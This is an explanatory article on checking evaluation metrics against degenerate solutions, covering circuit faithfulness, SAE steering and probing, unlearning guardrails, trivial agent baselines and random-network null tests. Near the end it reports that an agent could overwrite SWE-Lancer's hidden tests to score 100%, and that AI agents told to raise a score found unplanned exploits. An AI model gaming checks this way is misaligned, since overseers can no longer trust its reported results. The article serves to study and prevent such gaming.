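Sutter and colleagues had run a test of this kind on the largest Pythia model, training the map on one set of people's names and testing it on another. When the model had random weights, even the RevNet failed. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore exposed the false success on the random network without restricting the maps to linear ones.

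However, not all new inputs will expose a wrong algorithm. In the third task, the wrong algorithm also got a perfect score on held-out inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have revealed the mistake. The test needs inputs on which a map that has only learned the answers should fail.

### How often does a worse circuit win?

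A deliberate cheat proves that a wrong account can score well, but not that researchers often choose one by mistake. An October 2026 study of circuits gives some idea of how often they do. A circuit is a subnetwork that supposedly carries out a task. To test one, researchers keep the signals on its connections and replace those on all the others. They then measure faithfulness, which is how closely the output matches the full model's. The replacements can be signals from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros.

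Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. Their main faithfulness score was

F = −average of D(full model's output ‖ circuit's output),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always with resampling. (For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.) They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure, and described such reversals as an objective-level recovery gap, because a better search can't correct them.

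The experiments used four language-model tasks, including indirect object identification, for which earlier work had identified circuits, and ten models from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known circuits. The first experiment replaced some components of each circuit with the same number from outside it. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits across the language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

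In the second experiment, the circuits came from four automatic search methods. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients. ACDC tests connections and prunes those that matter little, while Edge-SP trains a mask that selects connections. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
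|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

With resampling, most of the mistakes were small. The wrongly preferred circuits from the search methods were on average about one to two percentage points worse, or one or two prompts in a hundred. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a mistake, so another sample of prompts could well reverse some of these pairs. Among the altered circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of about 50,500 pairs (0.7%) were misranked with a difference of at least five percentage points.

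Replacing signals with zeros is much riskier, and the corresponding figure is 10,607 pairs, or 21%. In one InterpBench model, zeroing misranked 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 61 points on average. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. With resampling, two other common scores misranked slightly more of the altered circuits than the Kullback–Leibler score did.

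Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes partly to the replacement signals. A circuit's components still receive some of these signals, so they operate under different conditions than in the full model, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work under those conditions. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then got the higher score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones.

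This shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals. But the search covered up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and that many attempts might also reverse correct rankings. The figure of 96 would be stronger evidence if it were reported with the result of the same search on correctly ranked pairs.

Their measure of the better circuit is also limited, as they acknowledge, because it compares answers, and a circuit can give the full model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses to produce them. The misranking rates therefore don't measure how often faithfulness favours a circuit with the wrong mechanism.

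## When a simple method matches an elaborate one, is the metric at fault

The metric is at fault if the simple method lacks the property the metric is meant to measure. If the simple method does have that property, the metric may be sound and the elaborate method unnecessary.

Most of the degenerate solutions so far, such as SAEs with frozen random parts, lacked something by construction, so their high scores counted against the metric. Prompts, filters and ordinary regressions are harder to classify. A prompt may fully meet one researcher's goals but none of another's, so the same scores can be taken as evidence that the simple method works or that the metric is at fault.

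### Steering a model with a prompt

Researchers often hope to use SAEs for steering, which means changing a language model's activations to push its output towards a concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on steering and on detecting concepts in text. It took 500 concepts for each task from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, and used two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

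For the detection task, another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote responses that express each concept. The test data also include responses without the concept, some of which use a related word in a different sense. Each method scores every response for how strongly the concept is present, and the metric is AUROC.

For the steering task, the steered model answers ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it follows the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

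score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely, it gets 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

The main simple method that uses activations is difference-in-means. It computes one direction,

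w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

It detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along w, and steers by adding a multiple of w to the activations. An SAE does both with the encoder and decoder directions of a single feature. Prompting does not edit the activations directly. For steering, a language model writes a prompt about the concept, which is placed before the user's instruction. For detection, a language model rates the passage.

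The table gives averages over both models and all the layers tested. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples. The bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word appears in a passage.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
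| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting legitimately solves the steering task, which is to get a concept into a fluent and relevant answer. Its high score therefore doesn't cast doubt on the metric, though it is a good reason not to use an SAE for this purpose. Researchers may still want to steer through activations because users can get around prompts, or because they want to understand what happens inside the model, but AxBench doesn't measure either of these advantages.

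The detection scores are more ambiguous. The bag-of-words classifier is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to find passages about a concept. But if a researcher takes a high AUROC as evidence that the model represents the concept along a particular direction, the classifier is an information-free rule, because it never receives the activations. Its AUROC of 0.914 shows that AUROC on these passages can't support the researcher's claim. Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits statistical regularities in text written by a language model.

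### Does choosing better features restore SAEs?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE results partly reflect poor descriptions of the features, so they also used the labelled training data to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score stayed about the same. Evidently, a feature that activates on a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

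*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. One feature of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary", but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". Another feature promotes the word "hair", and steering with it by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

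To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. They then amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The feature's output score is the increase in P. Discarding features with low output scores improved SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B. The table compares the results with those of Wu and colleagues.

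| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The nearly threefold gain they describe compares their filtered features with the scores in the original paper. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment changed the score more than filtering did. They suggest that their rerun differed from the original because they may have drawn different instructions or because the language model's ratings may be unstable. Either explanation makes small differences between the two papers'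 results hard to interpret.

The filtered average also covers fewer concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature and discarding the feature discards the concept. The averages for prompting and LoRA still include the difficult concepts. Even with this advantage, the SAEs score only about half as high as prompting.

More recent work also finds that feature selection matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This is a fair reply to the claim that SAEs steer badly, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Using labels also gives up a main advantage of SAEs, their ability to find features without labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not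 the best way to steer, and proposes adding related features whose directions are similar to a probe's.

### Logistic regression against SAE probes

SAEs might also be expected to help with classification. If their features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data than one that learns from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline was on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another.

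For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 features, selected as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse probing. The main baseline was an ordinary logistic regression on the activations themselves. They also tried four other standard classifiers.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. Picking the method with the best test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly, because every additional method is another chance to get a high score by luck.

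With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples came from a different distribution. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

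A stronger baseline also removed much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage. The original SAE probes read only the last token of each text and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they used each feature's maximum over the whole text while the baselines still read only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text.

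For classification, logistic regression has the target property whenever it correctly classifies new examples, and its success makes the SAE unnecessary. But the dataset can still be flawed. In one dataset of human and AI-generated text, a single SAE feature that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-generated texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A detector of final full stops would score well there without recognising AI writing, so a high score on that dataset is weak evidence that a method can recognise it. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the problem using an SAE, but later found that logistic regression could also have revealed it.

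Was the comparison fair to SAEs? In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the paper's two lead authors, one reader argued that even an ideal SAE might lose. Suppose an SAE found every feature in a layer and reconstructed the activations perfectly. It could still do badly for three reasons:

- The experiments used the same layer for every dataset, and the model might represent some concepts clearly only at another layer.
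- The model might not represent some concepts linearly at any layer. An ordinary probe could still combine many weakly related features.
- A complex concept might consist of hundreds of simple features, while the SAE probe could use at most 128.

The objection is that the test lacks a positive control. If a perfect SAE would also lose to the simple method, a loss is weak evidence that current SAEs find the wrong features. Another participant in the discussion agreed that using a single layer might favour ordinary probes, but doubted that it made much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs and suggest repeating the test on models whose true features are known, such as those trained on board games. Until someone does, their results are good evidence against using SAEs for this sort of classification, but much weaker evidence against using them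 to discover unknown features.

Other teams' results on classification are mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, in their case at detecting harmful intent, and became less enthusiastic about SAE research. They note that the comparison slightly favoured the probes, because SAEs had helped them find misleading patterns in the data that the probes might otherwise have learned.

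Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite result. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained probes to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. The training messages had to be synthetic for privacy reasons. On real messages, SAE probes found more personal information than probes on raw activations. But a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes on one measure and better on another. SAE probes can therefore be better than ordinary probes without being the best available method. Goodfire preferred them partly because a company can add new probes cheaply without retraining a model.

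### Unlearning without removing anything

A prompt can be a good steering method, but it can't remove knowledge from a model, as unlearning usually aims to do. A developer might want a model to forget someone's private data, for example, or information that could help build a weapon. The standard approach is to fine-tune the model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tests two alternatives that leave the model's weights unchanged: a prompt that tells the model to behave as if it lacked the knowledge, and a filter that checks the user's question or the model's answer. The knowledge is still in the weights, so both are degenerate solutions for a metric that is supposed to measure its removal.

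In the first benchmark, a model is supposed to forget the *Harry Potter* books. Another language model rates its answers to 300 questions on a scale from 0 to 5, based on how much familiarity with the books they reveal. The prompt roughly halved the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The prompt also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, whereas fine-tuning for 120 steps only lowered it to 55.7%. Testing unrelated abilities can therefore expose some bad prompts, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

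TOFU, the second benchmark, contains 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. A model first learns all of them and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The prompt had no effect here, but filtering the answers worked well. When GPT-4 checked whether an answer contained information about the forgotten authors, the system withheld 92.2% to 97.5% of the answers it should have, and it still answered at least 99.5% of the other questions correctly.

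An even simpler filter only searched for the forgotten authors' names. It withheld 100%, 94% and 92% of the relevant answers in the three versions of the task and didn't affect the others at all. This was possible because nearly every question names exactly one author. The name filter also broke one of TOFU's own metrics, the truth ratio, which is

average probability of wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer,

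with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. Most of the reworded correct answers contain the author's name, so the filter gives them a probability of zero and the ratio is undefined.

The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An answer such as "B" gives an output filter nothing to check, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. Llama 2 classified each question as suitable or unsuitable for a general college exam. For those classified as unsuitable, the software prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Lower is better on the first three topics, and higher is better for general knowledge. RMU and SSD are unlearning methods that change the weights.

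| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Question filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter is about as good as SSD on the dangerous topics and much better at preserving general knowledge. It doesn't match RMU on biology, where it lowers accuracy by 16.2 points and RMU lowers it by 32.5. The metric is still flawed despite this gap, because a better filter could recognise more of the questions and lower accuracy further without changing any of the model's weights, and because a model has to know the right answer to give a deliberately wrong one reliably.

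The conclusion changes if the aim is only to keep the information out of the output. Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through a company's servers and that they ask ordinary questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. Then a filter that reliably withholds the information achieves the aim, and expensive fine-tuning may be unnecessary. If the company releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the filter's score becomes misleading.

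Thaker and colleagues add that fine-tuning may not remove knowledge either, since other researchers have got fine-tuned models to reveal information about *Harry Potter* again. So scores based on ordinary answers can't show that any of these methods removes knowledge. Thaker and colleagues call for metrics that can distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning, possibly by examining the weights. TOFU already has one stricter test, which compares the model's scores with those of a model trained without the forgotten data. The filters would fail this test, at least without further work.

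Newer evaluations include the simple methods as baselines. *GUARD* (2025) proposes restricting a model's answers as it generates them, and compares this approach with fine-tuning, model editing, prompting and output filtering on TOFU, *Harry Potter* and a third benchmark, MUSE-News. Such comparisons show whether a more complicated method is worthwhile, but they still test the model's output rather than whether the knowledge has been removed. To test removal, evaluators would have to question the model without its filter. They could also retrain it briefly on related material and check whether it regains the knowledge faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

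### Baselines built by a language model

Good simple baselines take time to build, and researchers have little incentive to build a strong competitor to their own method. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave this job to Claude Opus 5. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that introduced new deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Claude had to write one script that could run for up to 30 minutes on four processors, without pretrained weights or internet access. They ran five attempts at each task.

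For each task they also defined a trivial predictor, which always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule that involves no fitting. In a classification task it might always choose the most common class, much like the deception detector that always answers "honest". They then measured the strength of the automatic baseline as

strength = (M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_deep − M_trivial),

where the three scores belong to the automatic baseline, the trivial predictor and the published deep learning method. A strength of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means that it matches the deep learning method.

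One task is to predict the force of a person's fingers from neural recordings. The trivial predictor has an error of 5.59 and the deep learning method an error of 1.95. The automatic baseline's published strength of 1.01 corresponds to an error of about 1.91. With a minus sign in front of the errors, so that higher is better, the calculation is

(−1.91 + 5.59) / (−1.95 + 5.59) = 3.68 / 3.64 ≈ 1.01.

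The automatic baseline is therefore very slightly better than the published method.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the deep learning method on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The strength was below 50% on six tasks. All six used raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates, but Claude did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of data.

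"Simple" is a loose description of these baselines. The prompt asked only for a reasonable model, and 47 of the 157 successful scripts used PyTorch, a neural network library. A high strength therefore suggests that a task doesn't need the published study's method, though it may still need a neural network. The task descriptions also stated the published score in at least 23 cases, and Claude may have encountered some of the studies or data during its own training. But memory doesn't seem to explain most of the success. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.82 when Claude received the data but no text from the paper, and 0.17 when it received the abstract and the test inputs but no training data.

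A weak automatic baseline is harder to interpret than a strong one. When Claude attempted the finger-force task in that separate experiment, the baseline's strength was only 0.15, even though Claude had the full paper and all the data. The usual task description asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement, but the one in this experiment did not. Anyone who saw only this result might have concluded that the task required deep learning.

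The ratio also depends heavily on the trivial predictor's score. In a task about how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's output has a correlation of 0.862 with the truth, compared with 0.973 for the deep learning method. Suppose a baseline reached 0.95. Its strength would be (0.95 − 0.862) / (0.973 − 0.862), or about 79%. Assuming that the trivial predictor scores zero would instead give about 98%.

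Even a strength of 1 doesn't show whether the deep learning method is unnecessary or the metric has failed. Ellington and colleagues had to drop one task from their experiments on computing time because the number of times a row appeared in the test file revealed its label. A program that only counted repeated rows could have done well on that task without learning anything about the science.

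## How does a researcher run such a test on their own metric?

The best time to test a metric is before scoring the new method, because a promising result gives the researcher a reason to stop looking for degenerate solutions, or to decide that a high-scoring one has the target property after all. The test needs only the scoring code, the test data and a clear statement of what the score is meant to show.

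### The procedure

1. State the target property precisely enough that someone else could tell when a system lacks it.
2. List systems that certainly lack it, and add at least one positive control.
3. Predict each system's score and write the prediction down.
4. Run all the systems through the pipeline that will score the real method, without changing the data, the settings or the code.
5. Report the highest-scoring degenerate solution beside the method.

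The researcher can often work out the predictions from the scoring formula alone, so the third step may take only a few minutes. If a degenerate solution scores higher than predicted, the metric has a gap that the researcher hadn't noticed. If a positive control scores lower than predicted, the code may have a bug.

The fourth step can also take little effort. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and its scoring code checks the final state of a database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of this code that didn't run any model. A recorded session in which an agent had succeeded scored 1. The score fell to 0 when the researchers corrupted one database entry in the session, and also when they changed an answer that the customer needed. But an empty session, in which the agent does nothing, passed 5 of the 115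 retail tasks, because the right outcome in those tasks was to change nothing and say nothing.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger problem of this kind in the airline tasks. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the GPT-4o agent may well have completed some of the possible tasks and the empty agent completed none. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show how each agent did on both kinds. From the 35% alone, a reader can't tell how much of the score an agent could earn by doing nothing.

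Zhu and colleagues' checklist for such benchmarks therefore asks developers to report the results of trivial agents and to provide a program that solves every task automatically, as a positive control. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, and none met all the reporting criteria.

### Candidates in order of effort

A researcher can write one line of code that returns the same output for every input, such as the most common answer, an empty reply or a fixed sentence. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind on UniEval, which rates a summary by asking a language model questions such as whether it is coherent and measuring the probability of "yes". The same text, which described itself as a coherent, consistent and relevant summary, was submitted for every news article. It scored 0.905,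 compared with 0.864 for human-written summaries. ROUGE-L, an older metric based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, gave the fixed text 0.126 and the human-written summaries 0.286.

A random output should resemble real output in obvious ways, such as length or the frequency of each answer. Otherwise it may fail just because of those differences. He et al. tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of higher quality. He et al. made nonsense by stringing together common four-word sequences in random order. The table shows the perplexity according to two language models.

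| Text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraphs | 25.6 | 3.0 |
| Nonsense from the 10 most common sequences | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Nonsense from the 50 most common | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Nonsense from the 100 most common | 18.2 | 4.0 |

GPT-2 scores all three kinds of nonsense better than real text. With RoBERTa, a researcher who tried only the last kind would have concluded that the metric was safe. Several settings of the same degenerate solution are therefore worth trying.

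Testing with shuffled labels takes more work because the researcher has to assign the labels to the wrong examples and retrain the method. If the retrained method still beats chance on new examples, information about the answers is leaking in somewhere. When there is nothing to train, the researcher can instead give each input the output meant for another.

Next, the researcher can withhold the information the score is supposed to depend on, as Chen did with the written explanations of features. The researcher can then try the metric on randomised networks, which requires a full run of the analysis for every random copy.

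A solution optimised against the metric usually takes the most effort, because someone has to study the scoring system and look for a way around it. Zhu and colleagues did this for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs that kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive the agent could reach. Anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that found such solutions on their own after the researchers told them to raise a score. The agents used methods the researchers had not predicted, such as exploiting the fact that the most frequent answer to a maths problem is often correct, and repeatedly retraining models from the luckiest random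 seed.

When nobody can name a system that completely lacks the property, the researcher can damage a good system by known amounts and check that the score falls accordingly. For example, a text that has lost 20% of its words should score below one that has lost 10%. He et al. count a metric as failing if damaged text scores no worse than the original.

This rule can be too lenient, as one of He and colleagues' own experiments shows. They replaced ten tokens in passages of about 256 tokens with random ones and scored the results with MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text using a language model's activations. With activations from GPT-2, damage at the start of the passages lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, while damage at the end lowered it to 0.005. With activations from RoBERTa, the score fell to 0.1 or less wherever the damage was. The GPT-2 version passes because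 0.949 is lower than 0.961, but its score barely changes when the errors are at the start. A researcher who had predicted the size of the drop would have noticed this problem.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure a language model's honesty. It defines an honest model as one that gives the answer when it knows it and admits when it doesn't. Its metric is the share of responses that contain no false statement. On 1,000 questions, the trained model gives 810 true answers and 90 false ones, and abstains on the other 100 (all numbers are invented). It scores (810 + 100)/1,000 = 91%.

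The simplest degenerate solution is the same model with every response replaced by "I don't know". It scores 100% but isn't honest in the laboratory's sense, because the model has just shown that it knows many of the answers.

One fix is to give 1 point for a true answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, and average the points. The trained model now scores (810 − 90)/1,000 = 0.72, and the model that always abstains scores 0.

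The researcher then looks for degenerate solutions to the new metric. One is to answer every question with "Some people know more about this than others". This is true but uninformative, and it earns a perfect score of 1. Another is to shuffle the trained model's responses among the questions. If the grader checks only whether a statement is true, "The Nile flows into the Mediterranean" earns a point even when the question was about the boiling point of water. The score stays at 0.72, so the metric can't be used to detect answers that are unrelated to the questions.

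The positive control reveals a different problem. A model that can answer only 300 of the 1,000 questions correctly, does so, and abstains on the other 700 is perfectly honest by the laboratory's definition. It can be compared with a model that can answer all 1,000 correctly but lies on 100 of them.

| System | No false statement | Points for true and false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 91% | 0.72 |
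| Always abstains | 100% | 0 |
| Always true but empty | 100% | 1.00 |
| Trained model, responses shuffled | 91% | 0.72 |
| Honest, knows 300 answers | 100% | 0.30 |
| Knows everything, lies 100 times | 90% | 0.80 |

The repaired metric scores the lying model higher than the honest one because it rewards knowledge as well as honesty. The original metric ranked them correctly, so the repair fixed one problem but introduced another. A researcher can notice this only by running the whole list again after every change.

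True but uninformative claims can inflate scores on real metrics too. FActScore and similar metrics split a text into claims and calculate the share that a reference source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive claims easily scored above 80%.

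Their repair chooses which claims to count before anyone checks them. No counted claim may follow from another, which removes repetition. Among the sets of claims that satisfy this rule, the software chooses the one with the largest total weight, where the weight of a claim *c* is

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

and H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this is a person". If a claim is 99% likely given H, its weight is about 0.01, while a claim that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3. The software drops claims that simply follow from H.

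Jiang and colleagues also considered a model that lists every possibility. If the model makes one claim that a coin landed heads and another that it landed tails, half of its claims are true. Suppose the software also extracts the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails. This claim is so improbable that it outweighs the other two combined, so the software counts only this one. Because it is false, the score drops from 50% to 0.

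### How unusual is a score among random networks?

A constant output needs only one run, but random networks differ from each other, so a comparison with just one of them could mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the paper that takes its name from the fMRI study of a dead fish, proposes a standard significance test. The researcher makes *B* random versions of the network, applies the same method and metric to each, and computes

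p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

The formula adds 1 to count the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the 99 random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. Without the added 1, a trained network that ranked first would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

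The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers and corrects for the number of tests. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving about 0.0042, and reaching that requires at least 239 random networks.

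The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks.

The first tested whether BERT's activations show if a film review is favourable. The researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the trained network all did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. A researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a large effect in every layer. These probe scores are therefore not good evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. They don't prove that it learned nothing either, especially as the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

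In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers were significantly better than their random counterparts. The paper explains that much of the information is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives passing through random layers. The other layers may therefore contain plenty of information about grammar, but the probe results don't show that training added to it.

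The third used Pythia with 160 million parameters and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, mainly because the random networks differed very little from each other. This is strong evidence that the trained layers learned something about geography, but not that they learned a lot.

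Comparing a result with fully randomised networks at a threshold of p ≤ 0.05 can still give a false positive in up to 5% of cases where there is nothing to find. The paper's claim that this comparison rules out every dead salmon is therefore slightly too strong.

### The null model decides the question

A different null model would have changed the conclusion of the geography experiment. The trained embeddings already encoded where places are. An entirely random network would have lacked that knowledge, so comparing against one would have tested whether training taught the network any geography at all. Keeping the embeddings tested whether the layers above them added anything. Both are reasonable questions, and a researcher who reports only "significantly better than random" leaves readers to guess which one the researcher tested.

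The table lists the main options and what a score clearly above each one suggests.

| Null model | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations contain information about the labels |
| All weights random | Training added to what the input and architecture provide |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | The layers add to what the embeddings provide |
| One block of layers random | The training of that block matters |
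| An earlier stage of training | Later training added something |
| Randomly rotated activations | The result depends on individual neurons |

Whether a null model is a useful test depends on the claim. For example, rotating the activations mixes the neurons together but preserves all the information. An ordinary linear probe scores the same after the rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match, so the comparison can't show whether the probe found something learned. But the rotation is a good test of the claim that one particular neuron represents a place, because it destroys anything special about single neurons.

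These comparisons seldom take enough time or compute to justify leaving them out. None of them requires training a new network when earlier stages are available, and the researcher can reuse activations they have already recorded when shuffling labels or rotating activations.

### A full audit: benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied nearly every part of this procedure to SAEBench, the standard set of metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By Chanin's criteria, a good metric should rise with an SAE's true quality and during training. It should also give the same SAE about the same score each time, distinguish different SAEs, and rank them consistently when minor settings change.

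The audit covers six metrics. Three resemble ones that Korznikov and colleagues used: sparse probing, auto-interpretability, and RAVEL, a test of causal editing. A fourth, called sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. The other two work by removing features:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for instance to recognise professions when all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the *N* features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
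- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes for several related classes, such as four professions. The researcher removes the *N* features that matter most to one probe. The score is the loss of accuracy in that probe minus the average loss in the others.

Chanin broke a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. The permuted version keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder, so each feature fires at the right time but has another feature's direction. The random version has random weights, with a threshold chosen so that about as many features fire as in the original (124.5 on average, compared with 124.7). The table gives average scores over three runs, with N = 10 for TPP and SCR.

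| Metric | Original | Permuted decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
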